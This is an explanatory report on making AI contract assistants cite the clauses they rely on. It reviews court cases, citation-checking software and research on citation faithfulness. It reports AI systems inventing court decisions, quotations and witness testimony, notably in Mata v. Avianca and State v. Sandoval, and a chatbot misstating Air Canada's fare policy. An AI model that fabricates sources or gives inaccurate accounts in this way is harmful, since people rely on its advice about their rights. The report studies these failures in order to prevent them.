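# Requiring AI contract advice to cite the clauses it relies on

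## What does it mean for an AI assistant to cite the clause behind its advice?

AI contract assistants use language models to answer questions about leases, subscriptions, insurance policies and commercial agreements in plain language. Some cite the source of an answer with a link, a clause number or a quotation. A citation requirement would make this mandatory. Every claim in an answer, meaning every checkable statement (usually a sentence or part of one), would need a recorded link, called clause-level provenance, to the specific clause or words that support it. How much this protects anyone depends on who is asking, which text the assistant had access to, and how contracts work, since the words that settle a question are often spread across several places.

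### Who asks, and about whose contract

Lawyers use these tools on agreements they are reviewing for a client or an employer. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI itself, reports in its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) that 74% of the legal professionals who use generative AI use it to review documents, and 49% use it to draft contracts. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) counted Microsoft as the fourth major AI company in five months to launch a legal product, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft's tools compare an agreement with a firm's playbook, which is its list of preferred positions, and trace related agreements to work out which terms remain in force. Microsoft reports that users of an early version kept roughly seven in ten of its suggested edits, so they were evidently reviewing the suggestions and rejecting some. A lawyer with the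 whole file open can follow a citation to its clause and judge how much weight to give it.

A consumer asking about a contract they already hold is in a weaker position. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of those 1,428, or about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it. Some of the chatbot users shared their conversations, which covered many subjects, including refunds, tenancy deposits, evictions and insurance. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely than other people to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). The consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 13% of AI search tool users often or always use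 the tools in place of a legal professional's advice.

Those figures cover all kinds of legal problems, and there is less evidence on contracts specifically. For *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) interviewed experts for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. The experts reported that people increasingly use general tools such as ChatGPT to check contracts, but they gave no figures.

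The remaining setting is a company's own chatbot explaining the company's own terms. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. The link was a citation of sorts, but the cited page contradicted the answer. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for both the chatbot's answer and the page, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

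Air Canada also tried to defend itself with the contractual terms in its tariff, but it filed only a description of them. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the defence because a party that wants to rely on a contract has to produce the relevant part. Companies' lawyers and staff have long had to follow this principle, and a citation requirement would apply a similar one to software.

### From a document to an answer

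A language model writes text in small pieces, predicting each one from all the text before it. To get an answer about a contract, the software includes the contract in that preceding text, along with the question and some instructions. *ContractEval* (2025), which tests how well models spot risky clauses, gives the model a full contract and a question, such as when the agreement takes effect. The model must return only the sentences that answer the question, or the phrase "no related clause".

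An AI assistant's contract advice draws on more than the contract. The model has also learned in training how contracts usually run and what words usually mean, and a finished sentence doesn't show which influence produced it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measured how much depends on the supplied text, using 1,244 questions in which the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time. When the redefinition was deleted, the model used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of the questions, as a person would. Even strong models, which are good at applying definitions, can't apply one they haven't been given.

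This matters because many assistants do not supply the whole contract. A company may hold thousands of agreements, and a single one can run to hundreds of pages with its attachments. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy: the system first searches the documents and then writes its answer from the passages found. Typically the software cuts the documents into passages in advance, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and hands the top few to the model. The answer then rests on the real documents instead of the model's general knowledge, and the retrieved passages are obvious candidates for citation. (How a program attaches a citation to a particular sentence is a separate piece of engineering.)

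The drawback is that the model has no access to anything the search missed. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on a public collection of commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the definition that the question depended on. Without that definition, a model's answer can be entirely faithful to the passages and still be wrong about the contract.

### Where a contract keeps its answers

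An invented example will help, and it is short enough to set out in full. A gym in England sells a membership at £40 a month. The contract consists of a set of standard terms and an order form, and these are the parts that matter:

- Clause 1.4: "'Minimum Term' means 12 months from your start date."
- Clause 7.1: "You can cancel at any time on 30 days' notice."
- Clause 7.4: "If you cancel before the end of the Minimum Term, you must pay the monthly fee for each remaining month of the Minimum Term."
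- Clause 14.2: "If the order form conflicts with these terms, the order form prevails."
- Order form: "Monthly fee: £40. Minimum term: 24 months."

Clause 1.4 is a definition, which fixes what a word means throughout the document. In other clauses, a capital letter is often the only sign that the word is defined. One of the contracts that Wu and Xiao used was a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an attachment, Exhibit A. A different clause obliged the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it had only the reporting clause and right when it also had the definition.

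Clause 7.1 is an operative clause, meaning one that gives someone a right or a duty. Clause 7.4 qualifies it by attaching a charge to that right in some circumstances. Drafters often flag exceptions and conditions with stock phrases that software can look for. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a study of the errors models make on contracts, prompts the model to collect exceptions, carve-outs, conditions and cross-references, and lists "subject to", "except" and "provided that" as signals. A cross-reference is a pointer from one clause to another, as in "subject to clause 7.4". The gym's clause 7.1 contains neither a signal phrase nor a cross-reference. Many real clauses also lack both, and a reader finds the qualification only by reading on.

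Schedules (American contracts tend to call them exhibits) are attachments that hold details such as price lists, specifications or the list of trademarks above. The gym's order form similarly records the terms particular to one customer. When a contract has several parts, they can disagree. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models detect such problems, describes several kinds, including key terms with inconsistent definitions and sections with conflicting deadlines or penalties. Contracts deal with this through a clause that ranks the documents. The gym's standard terms and its order form give different minimum terms, and clause 14.2 determines which one applies.

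The answer to a question about a contract can also depend on mandatory law, which applies whatever the parties have written. English law, for instance, makes unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable against the consumer. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, expects firms' chatbots to take such law into account. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent has to reflect the customer's rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 if the goods are faulty, the separate rules for customers who change their minds, and the firm's own terms, which may be more generous than either and allow a longer returns period.

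The same thing happens with larger purchases. *AI tools give buyers false confidence while overlooking red flags* (Williams, 2026) reports a warning from Richard Bootle, co-founder of BuySecure, to Australian home buyers who put their purchase contracts through ChatGPT. He said that a clause can look harmless in a summary and still be expensive under Queensland or New South Wales legislation. Bootle recommends specialised review platforms over general chatbots, so his view of ChatGPT should be discounted somewhat, but he is plainly right about the role of state law.

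### Document, clause and span

Citations vary in how exact they are. The least exact kind names only a document, as in "see your membership agreement", and leaves the gym member to search it. A pinpoint citation also names the page, paragraph or clause, as in "clause 7.1 of your membership agreement". A span is narrower still. It is a continuous stretch of source text identified by its start and end positions, so software can highlight the exact words on the screen.

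A longer citation can be better evidence than the narrowest one, which many designers prefer because it is the quickest to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long documents cut into chunks of between one and 32 sentences, and asked for answers that cited the chunks. Another model judged how well the cited text supported each statement. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, so that longer chunks would not score higher merely by containing more. Scores were lowest with chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight, roughly a paragraph. Moving from the finest chunks to the best size raised the citation score by 40% in the median case, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

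Their explanation is that a sentence often depends on the ones around it. For example, one sentence may name a person and the next give the relationship that the claim is about, so citing only one of them proves little. The test documents included Wikipedia articles and government reports but no contracts, so the 40% figure should not be applied to contracts. The same problem probably occurs in contracts, though, because a clause can depend heavily on a definition many pages away, which even a paragraph-sized citation would leave out.

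### Five questions about any citation

A citation can be right in at least five senses, and an answer can satisfy some of them but not others.

1. Does the source exist? A citation to a source that does not exist, or a quotation that appears nowhere in a real one, is a fabricated citation. When the contract is already open on the screen there is little doubt about the document itself. The question bites harder when an assistant cites a statute or a court case that the reader has never seen.

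2. Is the quotation verbatim? A verbatim check is a software comparison that confirms a quotation appears in the source word for word. Small changes count, because "may" and "must" give the parties different obligations.

3. Does the cited text support the claim? Support means that the cited text, read alone, is enough to establish the whole claim. Air Canada's link failed at this point, since the page was real and contradicted the chatbot. Citing a real source for something it does not contain makes it a misrepresented source.

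4. Is the citation complete? Completeness means that the cited text includes every clause that would change the answer. The distributor's reporting clause fails if it stands alone, because the definition of "Trademarks" changes who has to report what. When a quotation is accurate but misleads because a qualifying passage is missing, the fault is selective quotation. To judge support, a checker needs only the claim and the cited words. To judge completeness, the same checker needs the entire contract, schedules and order form included.

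5. Does the term have legal effect? Mandatory law may have made the clause unenforceable, or may give the customer a right that the contract never mentions. No quotation from the contract can settle this, however long it is.

Suppose a member of the gym asks the assistant at the end of month 8 whether they can leave. The assistant replies, "You can cancel at any time on 30 days' notice", and cites clause 7.1, quoting it exactly. The reply is still misleading, because clause 7.4 and the order form affect what leaving would cost.

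## What do the court cases on AI-generated citations show?

Court filings are a good place to look for bad AI-generated citations because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each source. Most of the errors they find concern precedent (earlier decisions cited to show what the law is), and few concern the wording of a contract. The cases still show which errors come to light when somebody opens the source. In one of them, a 2026 murder appeal in New Mexico, the source was a document the lawyer already had.

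### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for their reply. They said their research subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, at least six of the cases they cited did not exist. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained more false citations.

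In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that two lawyers in the case had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did once doubts arose. He made them and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

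The fake copies are the most relevant part of the story for contract assistants. Asking an assistant to show its source proves nothing if the assistant also writes the source. The source text has to come from somewhere the model cannot alter, such as a court's records or the contract file.

### How many cases there are, and who is in them

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025. He includes a decision when the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, meaning content that an AI system made up. An accusation alone is not enough, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. His page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

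Other collections give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three in early June. Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of American case law, had put warnings on 889 and 797 respectively. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases, which reached 100 in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

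A breakdown of the cases by type of error would be more useful. Charlotin labels the errors in each case, listing ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law for *Mata*, but he does not total these labels across the database. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a remark by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Such a shift is plausible, since a wholly invented case is the easiest error to catch, but the remark is one court's observation rather than a count of cases.

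New cases may also be getting rarer. Charlotin's figures for 2026, which Robert gives by quarter, fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. As recently as June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of software that verifies legal citations, found that hallucinated citations in filings were still growing steadily. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better AI models and tools. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models behave when legal authority is missing, cites evidence that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may well be right about the newest ones. Some of the drop could also be due to delay, because recent decisions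 take time to reach his list, which depends partly on referrals.

Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared about 955 such American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 and calculated a rate of one in 41,000. Nobody knows how many of those 40 million cases involved any AI, so the rate does not measure how likely an AI-assisted brief is to contain a false citation. The count of 955 is also too low, as Clio acknowledges, because some false citations go unnoticed. UNC Law Library adds that an error becomes visible only if somebody catches it and a court then writes about it.

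That last condition matters a great deal for contracts. In litigation, an opponent gains by finding the other side's mistakes. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease has no opponent reading the answer, and may act on it without anyone checking it against the lease.

Most of the people in the American part of the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the records on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries, of which 885 were for people representing themselves and 587 were for lawyers. Pfefferkorn's Stanford study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined lawyers' filings in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms or public bodies, of which half were lawyers practising alone and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from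 the defendant's in 31%.

Those proportions do not show that small firms make more mistakes per filing, because, as Pfefferkorn points out, most American lawyers work in small or solo practices. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, though two firms with more than a thousand lawyers still appear in her sample. She attributes the other cases mostly to the pressure of heavy caseloads, little support staff, and tools marketed as saving time. Lawyers under that pressure could check a cited contract clause without a research subscription, but they would have no more time to read it.

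Vaquill found that contract was the most common area of law among the lawyers' entries in the database, with 135, ahead of tort (claims for injury and similar wrongs) with 76. That figure is not a count of errors about what a contract says. In two disputes over agreements, the reported errors were about precedent. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), describes an appeal over a mortgage foreclosure in which one side's papers contained 23 fake citations. After the opposing lawyer spotted the first six, the side that had cited them added more in its replies. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts dispute over insurance cover barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after three filings with false case citations and holdings.

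Charlotin's database has a label for errors about exhibits and submissions, the documents that parties put before a court. The label would cover errors about a contract filed as evidence, and Charlotin applied it to a Maine mortgage case decided in the same month as *Mata*. But he describes the typical entry as a fake citation, so the database is much better evidence about invented law than about misread documents.

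### Decisions of 2026

The sums that courts order depend on more than the citations. In Vaquill's count, the largest American amount involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court issued orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The median is $3,000. The figures mix penalties with awards of the other side's legal fees, and judges also respond to how candid the lawyer was. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she accepted responsibility. In June, the Ninth Circuit ordered each of the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* to pay $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It noted that an earlier admission and apology might have led to lighter sanctions.

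In the Oregon case, after the fake cases came to light, a revised filing dropped them but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who did something similar. When told that the words he had quoted did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the wrong account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

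Both lawyers fixed the citation but left the claim unchanged. A contract assistant could easily do the same if it deletes any quotation that fails a verbatim check but keeps the sentence the quotation was meant to support. The gym member would then see the same mistake without the best clue that something was wrong.

Some of these cases involve AI tools made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted to the Sixth Circuit to using CoCounsel, an assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library cites *Farris* as an example of errors from research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation. These tools still make mistakes in tests. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author, according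 to *Commit or Abstain?*, had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

It is hard to establish how often such tools are to blame. Pfefferkorn found that only 34 of her 114 cases identified a tool, with ChatGPT accounting for 18 and Westlaw's tools for six. The lawyer in *Fletcher* named two legal research services among her sources, but the court never determined which source had produced the errors. *Farris* does show that avoiding general chatbots doesn't eliminate the problem.

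### The invented witnesses

In the New Mexico case *State v. Sandoval*, Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, asked ChatGPT to summarise material from the case, not to find law. He had taken on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who received a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. An appeal court works from the trial record rather than hearing the witnesses again, so the brief has to tell the judges what each witness said. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and expected "a bulletproof summary" in return.

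The brief Aarons filed contained testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, also lists testimony that three other people had not given, including an account of threats by the defendant and a description of the shooter's clothes. The brief also misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's own decisions. According to Olaque's *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (2026), Aarons told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings."

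In September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. He had not told his client, Sandoval, that the brief contained false material. The court also threw out all the briefs in the appeal, which has to start again with new ones. Sandoval now has a public defender.

Aarons's situation is much closer to contract advice than *Mata* is. The lawyers in *Mata* wanted precedents they did not have, and they would have needed a good legal database to check the answer. Aarons wanted a plain account of a long transcript he already had, which is also what people want when they paste in a lease or an insurance policy. The model made things up even though it had been given the transcript.

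A requirement to cite the transcript would probably have exposed the four invented witnesses, the worst of the errors. Each statement about a witness would have needed a page and line, and a text search for the invented names would have found nothing. The false testimony attributed to other people would have been harder to catch. A verbatim check would have worked if the brief had put the testimony in quotation marks, but if it had paraphrased, somebody would have had to open the cited page and read what the witness said. That is still far less work than rereading a murder trial, which is the best practical argument for citations that these cases offer.

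ChatGPT could have invented page numbers as well as testimony, so software would have to check each reference against the transcript. That check would not catch errors in the transcript itself, which was computer-generated. If the transcription program had gotten a witness's words wrong, a link would have led Aarons to the same wrong words, and Aarons would have needed the recording to correct them. A scanned contract can have the same problem if the program that converts the image to text misreads a figure.

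*Sandoval* is also a single case, and Scarcella does not report which version of ChatGPT Aarons used or how much of the transcript it processed. If the model received only part of the transcript, the failure resembles the retrieval problem that Wu and Xiao measured with definitions. If it received the whole transcript and still invented witnesses, the failure is worse, and better searching would not fix it.

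### What opening the source would reveal

The errors in these cases differ a good deal in how easily a link exposes them.

| Error | Example | What a reader finds on opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | At least six in *Mata* | No such decision |
| Invented case name attached to a real decision's reference | A type that Lexis plans to flag | A real decision in an unrelated case |
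| False quotation from a real source | *D'Ambrosio v. Meta*, a Seventh Circuit case of 2026 | The quoted words are missing |
| Misrepresented source | Two precedents in *Sandoval* | A real decision, which the reader must compare with the claim |
| Invented witness | Four in *Sandoval* | Nobody of that name in the transcript |
| Outdated source | A type that Charlotin records | The quoted words, which a later court has overturned |

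Even the first row is less certain than it looks. Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order in *Mata* as a warning to others. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then both took in the full text of *Varghese* and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within a few days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision that shares its volume and page number. A working link shows that a document exists, but it may not be the right one.

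Misrepresented sources take the most effort to catch because the citation is correct and only the claim about the source is wrong. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes a search in KeyCite, the Westlaw service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. A quick skim may even reassure the reader, since the decision often concerns a related area of law. Air Canada's link to its own bereavement policy likewise led to a real source that did not support the claim.

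The last row comes closest to the gym member's difficulty with clause 7.1. A lawyer can quote an overturned decision word for word and link to the correct line, but the ruling that overturned it is in a different document. Since long before ChatGPT, American lawyers have had services such as KeyCite to warn them when a decision has been overturned. The gym member has no similar service to direct them from clause 7.1 to clause 7.4 and the order form.

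## How does software link a statement to a clause, and what can it guarantee?

Software can link an answer to a contract in several ways, and the choice affects which mistakes reach the reader. Some designs prevent the software from displaying a quotation that is not in the contract, which would have kept the invented testimony in *Sandoval* from appearing as a quotation. But no design can establish that the quoted clause is the only relevant one.

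### From contract to citation

The software first splits the contract into units that a link can point to, usually sentences or clauses, and numbers them. This is easier with contracts than with most documents because drafters have already numbered the clauses, but the split can still separate words that belong together. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a collection of legal questions from Canadian federal statutes, and cut the longest statutes at their Part headings so that each piece would fit into the model that wrote the questions. A piece could then depend on a definition in another piece, so they let the model decline any excerpt that relied too heavily on missing text. An assistant that answers customers also needs to be able to decline when it is missing text that the answer depends on.

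Next, if the contract is too long to give to the model whole, a search retrieves the relevant units. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite as they write with systems that add citations afterwards. In both cases, citation quality depended most on retrieval, as Wu and Xiao's results on missing definitions would suggest.

The model then writes the answer, its claims are linked to the units, and the software checks the links and displays the source. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples for programmers, uses a very simple display that puts a number after each claim and lists the quoted sentences underneath. For a contract, opening the document at the cited clause and highlighting the words is better, because the reader can then see the neighbouring clauses. For example, a gym member taken to clause 7.1 would find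 clause 7.4 a few lines further down, but a box containing only clause 7.1 would leave it out.

### Four ways to attach the link

In the simplest design, the model writes a unit's number after each claim and the software looks up the text. Because the software copies the words from the contract, the model cannot misquote them, but it can still pick the wrong number. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *C2-Cite* that models trained to cite with bracketed numbers sometimes misread what a number refers to, or produce numbers that match no source. Software can reject a number that does not exist, but a link to clause 1.4 passes this check even if the model needed clause 7.4.

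Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers programmers such a feature. According to its documentation, *Citations*, the software first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude then writes an answer with citations in a compact internal format, which the software converts into the quoted words and their location. For plain text, the location gives the positions of the quotation's first character and the first character after it, counting from zero. In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the answer "green" links to characters 0 to 20. If clause 7.1 of the gym's terms began at character 5210, the link to its 46 characters would run from 5210 to 5256.

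For a PDF, the link gives page numbers. Programmers can also divide a document into blocks themselves, and the link then gives the block number. This suits contracts, because each clause and its subparagraphs can form one block.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* described the links as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. A valid pointer means that the quoted words exist at that location. The feature does not guarantee that every claim has a citation, so the current documentation tells programmers who extract particular facts to check that each has at least one. Claude also cannot cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text. Programmers can supply background information in a separate field, which Claude reads but cannot cite. If the gym put the details of the order form there, the 24-month term could influence the answer without appearing as a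 source.

Other systems ask the model to copy out the words it relies on, then search the source for them. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a news summariser that does this because language models miscount when asked for character positions. The software accepts a close match if there is no exact one, and drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find. About 97% of the main model's quotations matched, compared with roughly 90% for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The software can match the wrong passage if the same words occur twice. Contracts often repeat phrases, and "on 30 days' notice" could easily appear in one clause about cancelling and in another about price rises.

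Getting a model to copy exactly takes some engineering. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods, which it calls FullCite, on two small open models. One method only asked the model for exact quotations. Another restricted the model's choice of words within a quotation so that it could only reproduce text from the source. The third let the model quote imperfectly, then replaced the quotation with the most similar passage from the cited document if the two had a word overlap of at least 70%.

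On one set of general-knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 12.80 out of 100 for citing the right passage when simply prompted to do so. The score rose to 55.11 with restricted writing and 61.87 with substitution. On biomedical questions, however, substitution lowered the other model's score from 28.84 to 20.90. With a prompt alone, both models were better at naming the right document than at finding the right words in it. People asking about a contract usually know which document they mean, so they need the model to find the right words, which is the harder task. The models also tended to cite the documents that came first, with 81.8% of the citations on biomedical questions going to the first two of five. The same tendency would be a problem in a contract, where schedules and order forms often come last.

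A 70% overlap threshold is also too loose for contracts. "You can cancel at any time on 90 days' notice" shares nine words with clause 7.1, out of 11 different words across the two sentences. The overlap is 82%, so the software would accept the quotation and replace it with the real clause. The reader would see the true notice period, but an answer based on 90 days would have a citation that looks valid.

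Software can also choose the evidence before the model writes. A survey by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found that 58% of the methods that cite outside text retrieve it before writing, while 18% look for evidence afterwards. Guan's program is a strict version of the first approach. It extracts short claims from the documents, ties each one to a quotation, selects the claims worth including, and has the model write sentences from those alone. Each sentence must end with the identifiers of the claims behind it, and the software drops any sentence whose identifiers it cannot read, so every remaining sentence can be traced to some passage in the source. The weak point is the selection step, because if it leaves out clause 7.4, the model that writes the answer receives no information about the charge.

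The remaining design lets the model answer freely, then uses a second process to find support for each sentence. This works with any model, and even with an answer already given by another company's chatbot. Guan tested it by adding citations only after the writing and keeping the rest of the program the same. The cited text supported the sentence 79% of the time, down only from 84%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation. Saxena and colleagues likewise found a trade-off between covering more claims and citing correctly.

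Guan treats the uncited sentences as a defect, but they could be useful to a gym member, since a missing citation is a warning that the software found nothing. A bigger problem is that a search made after the answer is written favours text that resembles the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models apply legal rules, describes a checker that falls back on similarity of meaning when a model gives no usable citation, and acknowledges that this may pick a closely related but incorrect clause. If the answer is that a member can cancel at any time, clause 7.1 matches it almost perfectly and clause 7.4 less well, so the search will tend to confirm whatever the model wrote.

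For a single contract, the best starting point is probably to number the clauses and have the software copy their text, because this rules out misquotation with little effort. A developer can add a second process to look for clauses the model missed.

### Checking a quotation word for word

When the model writes the quotation itself, software has to compare it with the contract, and requiring an exact character match is too strict. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, the software dropped the hyphen from "self-improvement" when it extracted text from a PDF, so the displayed quotation reads "selfimprovement". An exact match against that text would reject a quotation in which the model spelled the word correctly.

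Xu and colleagues handle this by grading the match. Their check involves no AI model, and a simplified version looks like this:

```
function check(quote, source):
    if quote is in source:                return "exact"
    if tidy(quote) is in tidy(source):    return "normalised"
    if strip(quote) is in strip(source):  return "cleaned"
```

    fragments = split(quote)
    found = number of fragments that are in source
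    if found = number of fragments:       return "assembled"
    if found >= half of the fragments:    return "partial"
    return "unsupported"
```

Here "tidy" evens out spaces and line breaks and removes the formatting marks for bold and italics. "Strip" also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. Xu and colleagues deleted every question that had a partial or unsupported quotation, and accepted the other grades.

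Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their collection and gave it the relevant statute with each question. Of its quotations, 68.9% were exact or normalised, and 80.2% were traceable once the check also allowed for other reformatting and joined fragments. Without the lenient grades, the check would have rejected about one in nine of all the quotations even though they came from the statute. When the researchers withheld the statute, the same model still produced quotations, but 83.2% of them matched nothing in the statute.

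The "assembled" grade exists because lawyers often draft a provision as the opening of a sentence followed by several lettered paragraphs that complete it. In one example from Xu and colleagues, about a Canadian ban on home purchases by non-Canadians, the evidence joins the opening words "non-Canadian means" to paragraph (b), which covers corporations formed outside Canada. Paragraph (b) would not be a sentence without the opening. The skipped words describe other kinds of buyer, so leaving them out changes nothing for a corporation, and a lawyer would quote the provision the same way.

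In some lists, though, quoting the opening words with only one paragraph changes the meaning. Suppose a lease lets the landlord keep the deposit if (a) the tenant owes rent and (b) the landlord has given written notice. Joining the opening words to paragraph (a) alone drops the notice condition, yet every quoted fragment still matches the lease. The word "and" makes both conditions necessary, but it may be in the part that the quotation skips.

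A quotation containing an omission mark can mislead even when every quoted word is verbatim. In "You can cancel at any time … before the end of the Minimum Term", the first half comes from the gym's clause 7.1 and the second half from clause 7.4. The check returns "assembled" because both halves are verbatim, but the quotation leaves out the charge for leaving early. Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote their answers not to use omission marks inside quotations. A contract assistant could go further by requiring all the fragments to come from one clause, in their original order, and by displaying the skipped words in grey.

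### How much text a link should cover

A designer also has to decide how long a citation should be. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found, as noted earlier, that paragraph-sized citations tend to work better than single sentences. They put 585 questions to two Meta models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion. They gave each model the complete document, so a failed search could not affect the results.

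The best citation size produced a median gain of 40%. Gains ranged from 2% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, both on claims that cited 16 to 31 sentences. The best size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text.

The models tended to find the right part of the document but not the exact sentences. When the units were single sentences, claims that cited eight to 15 sentences had about nine separate citations, and the judging model considered only 30% to 39% of them relevant. A reader would have to look in about nine places to check one claim. A rule requiring the narrowest possible quotation could therefore produce citations that look precise but take longer to check.

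Short quotations help readers when they are sufficient. In Guan's study, people needed 31 seconds to check a claim against a cited passage, 14 seconds with a short span, and 9 seconds with the program's own, even shorter quotations. Wang and colleagues did not time anyone, and they leave open how to balance the model's needs with the reader's. For a contract, a sensible compromise would be to link to the whole clause and highlight its most important words. The right size would still need testing on contracts, which Guan's study left out.

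### Whether the clause produced the answer

A passage can support an answer without having caused it. A model may have learned in training that gyms usually require 30 days' notice, answer on that basis, and attach clause 7.1, which happens to agree. Researchers call such a citation correct but unfaithful. The answer is right for this member, but the model might give the same answer to a customer whose contract requires 60 days.

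van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see what leads it to add a citation. They asked it simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far each change pushed the model towards typing the opening bracket of a citation instead of a full stop.

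The citations depended heavily on matching names. The model's internal values registered that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and this signal fed into the later steps that produced the bracket. The values at the point where the model wrote the answer were not among the most influential, although van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be if the citation really followed from the answer. When they amplified the parts of the model that favoured citing, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, while the answers hardly changed.

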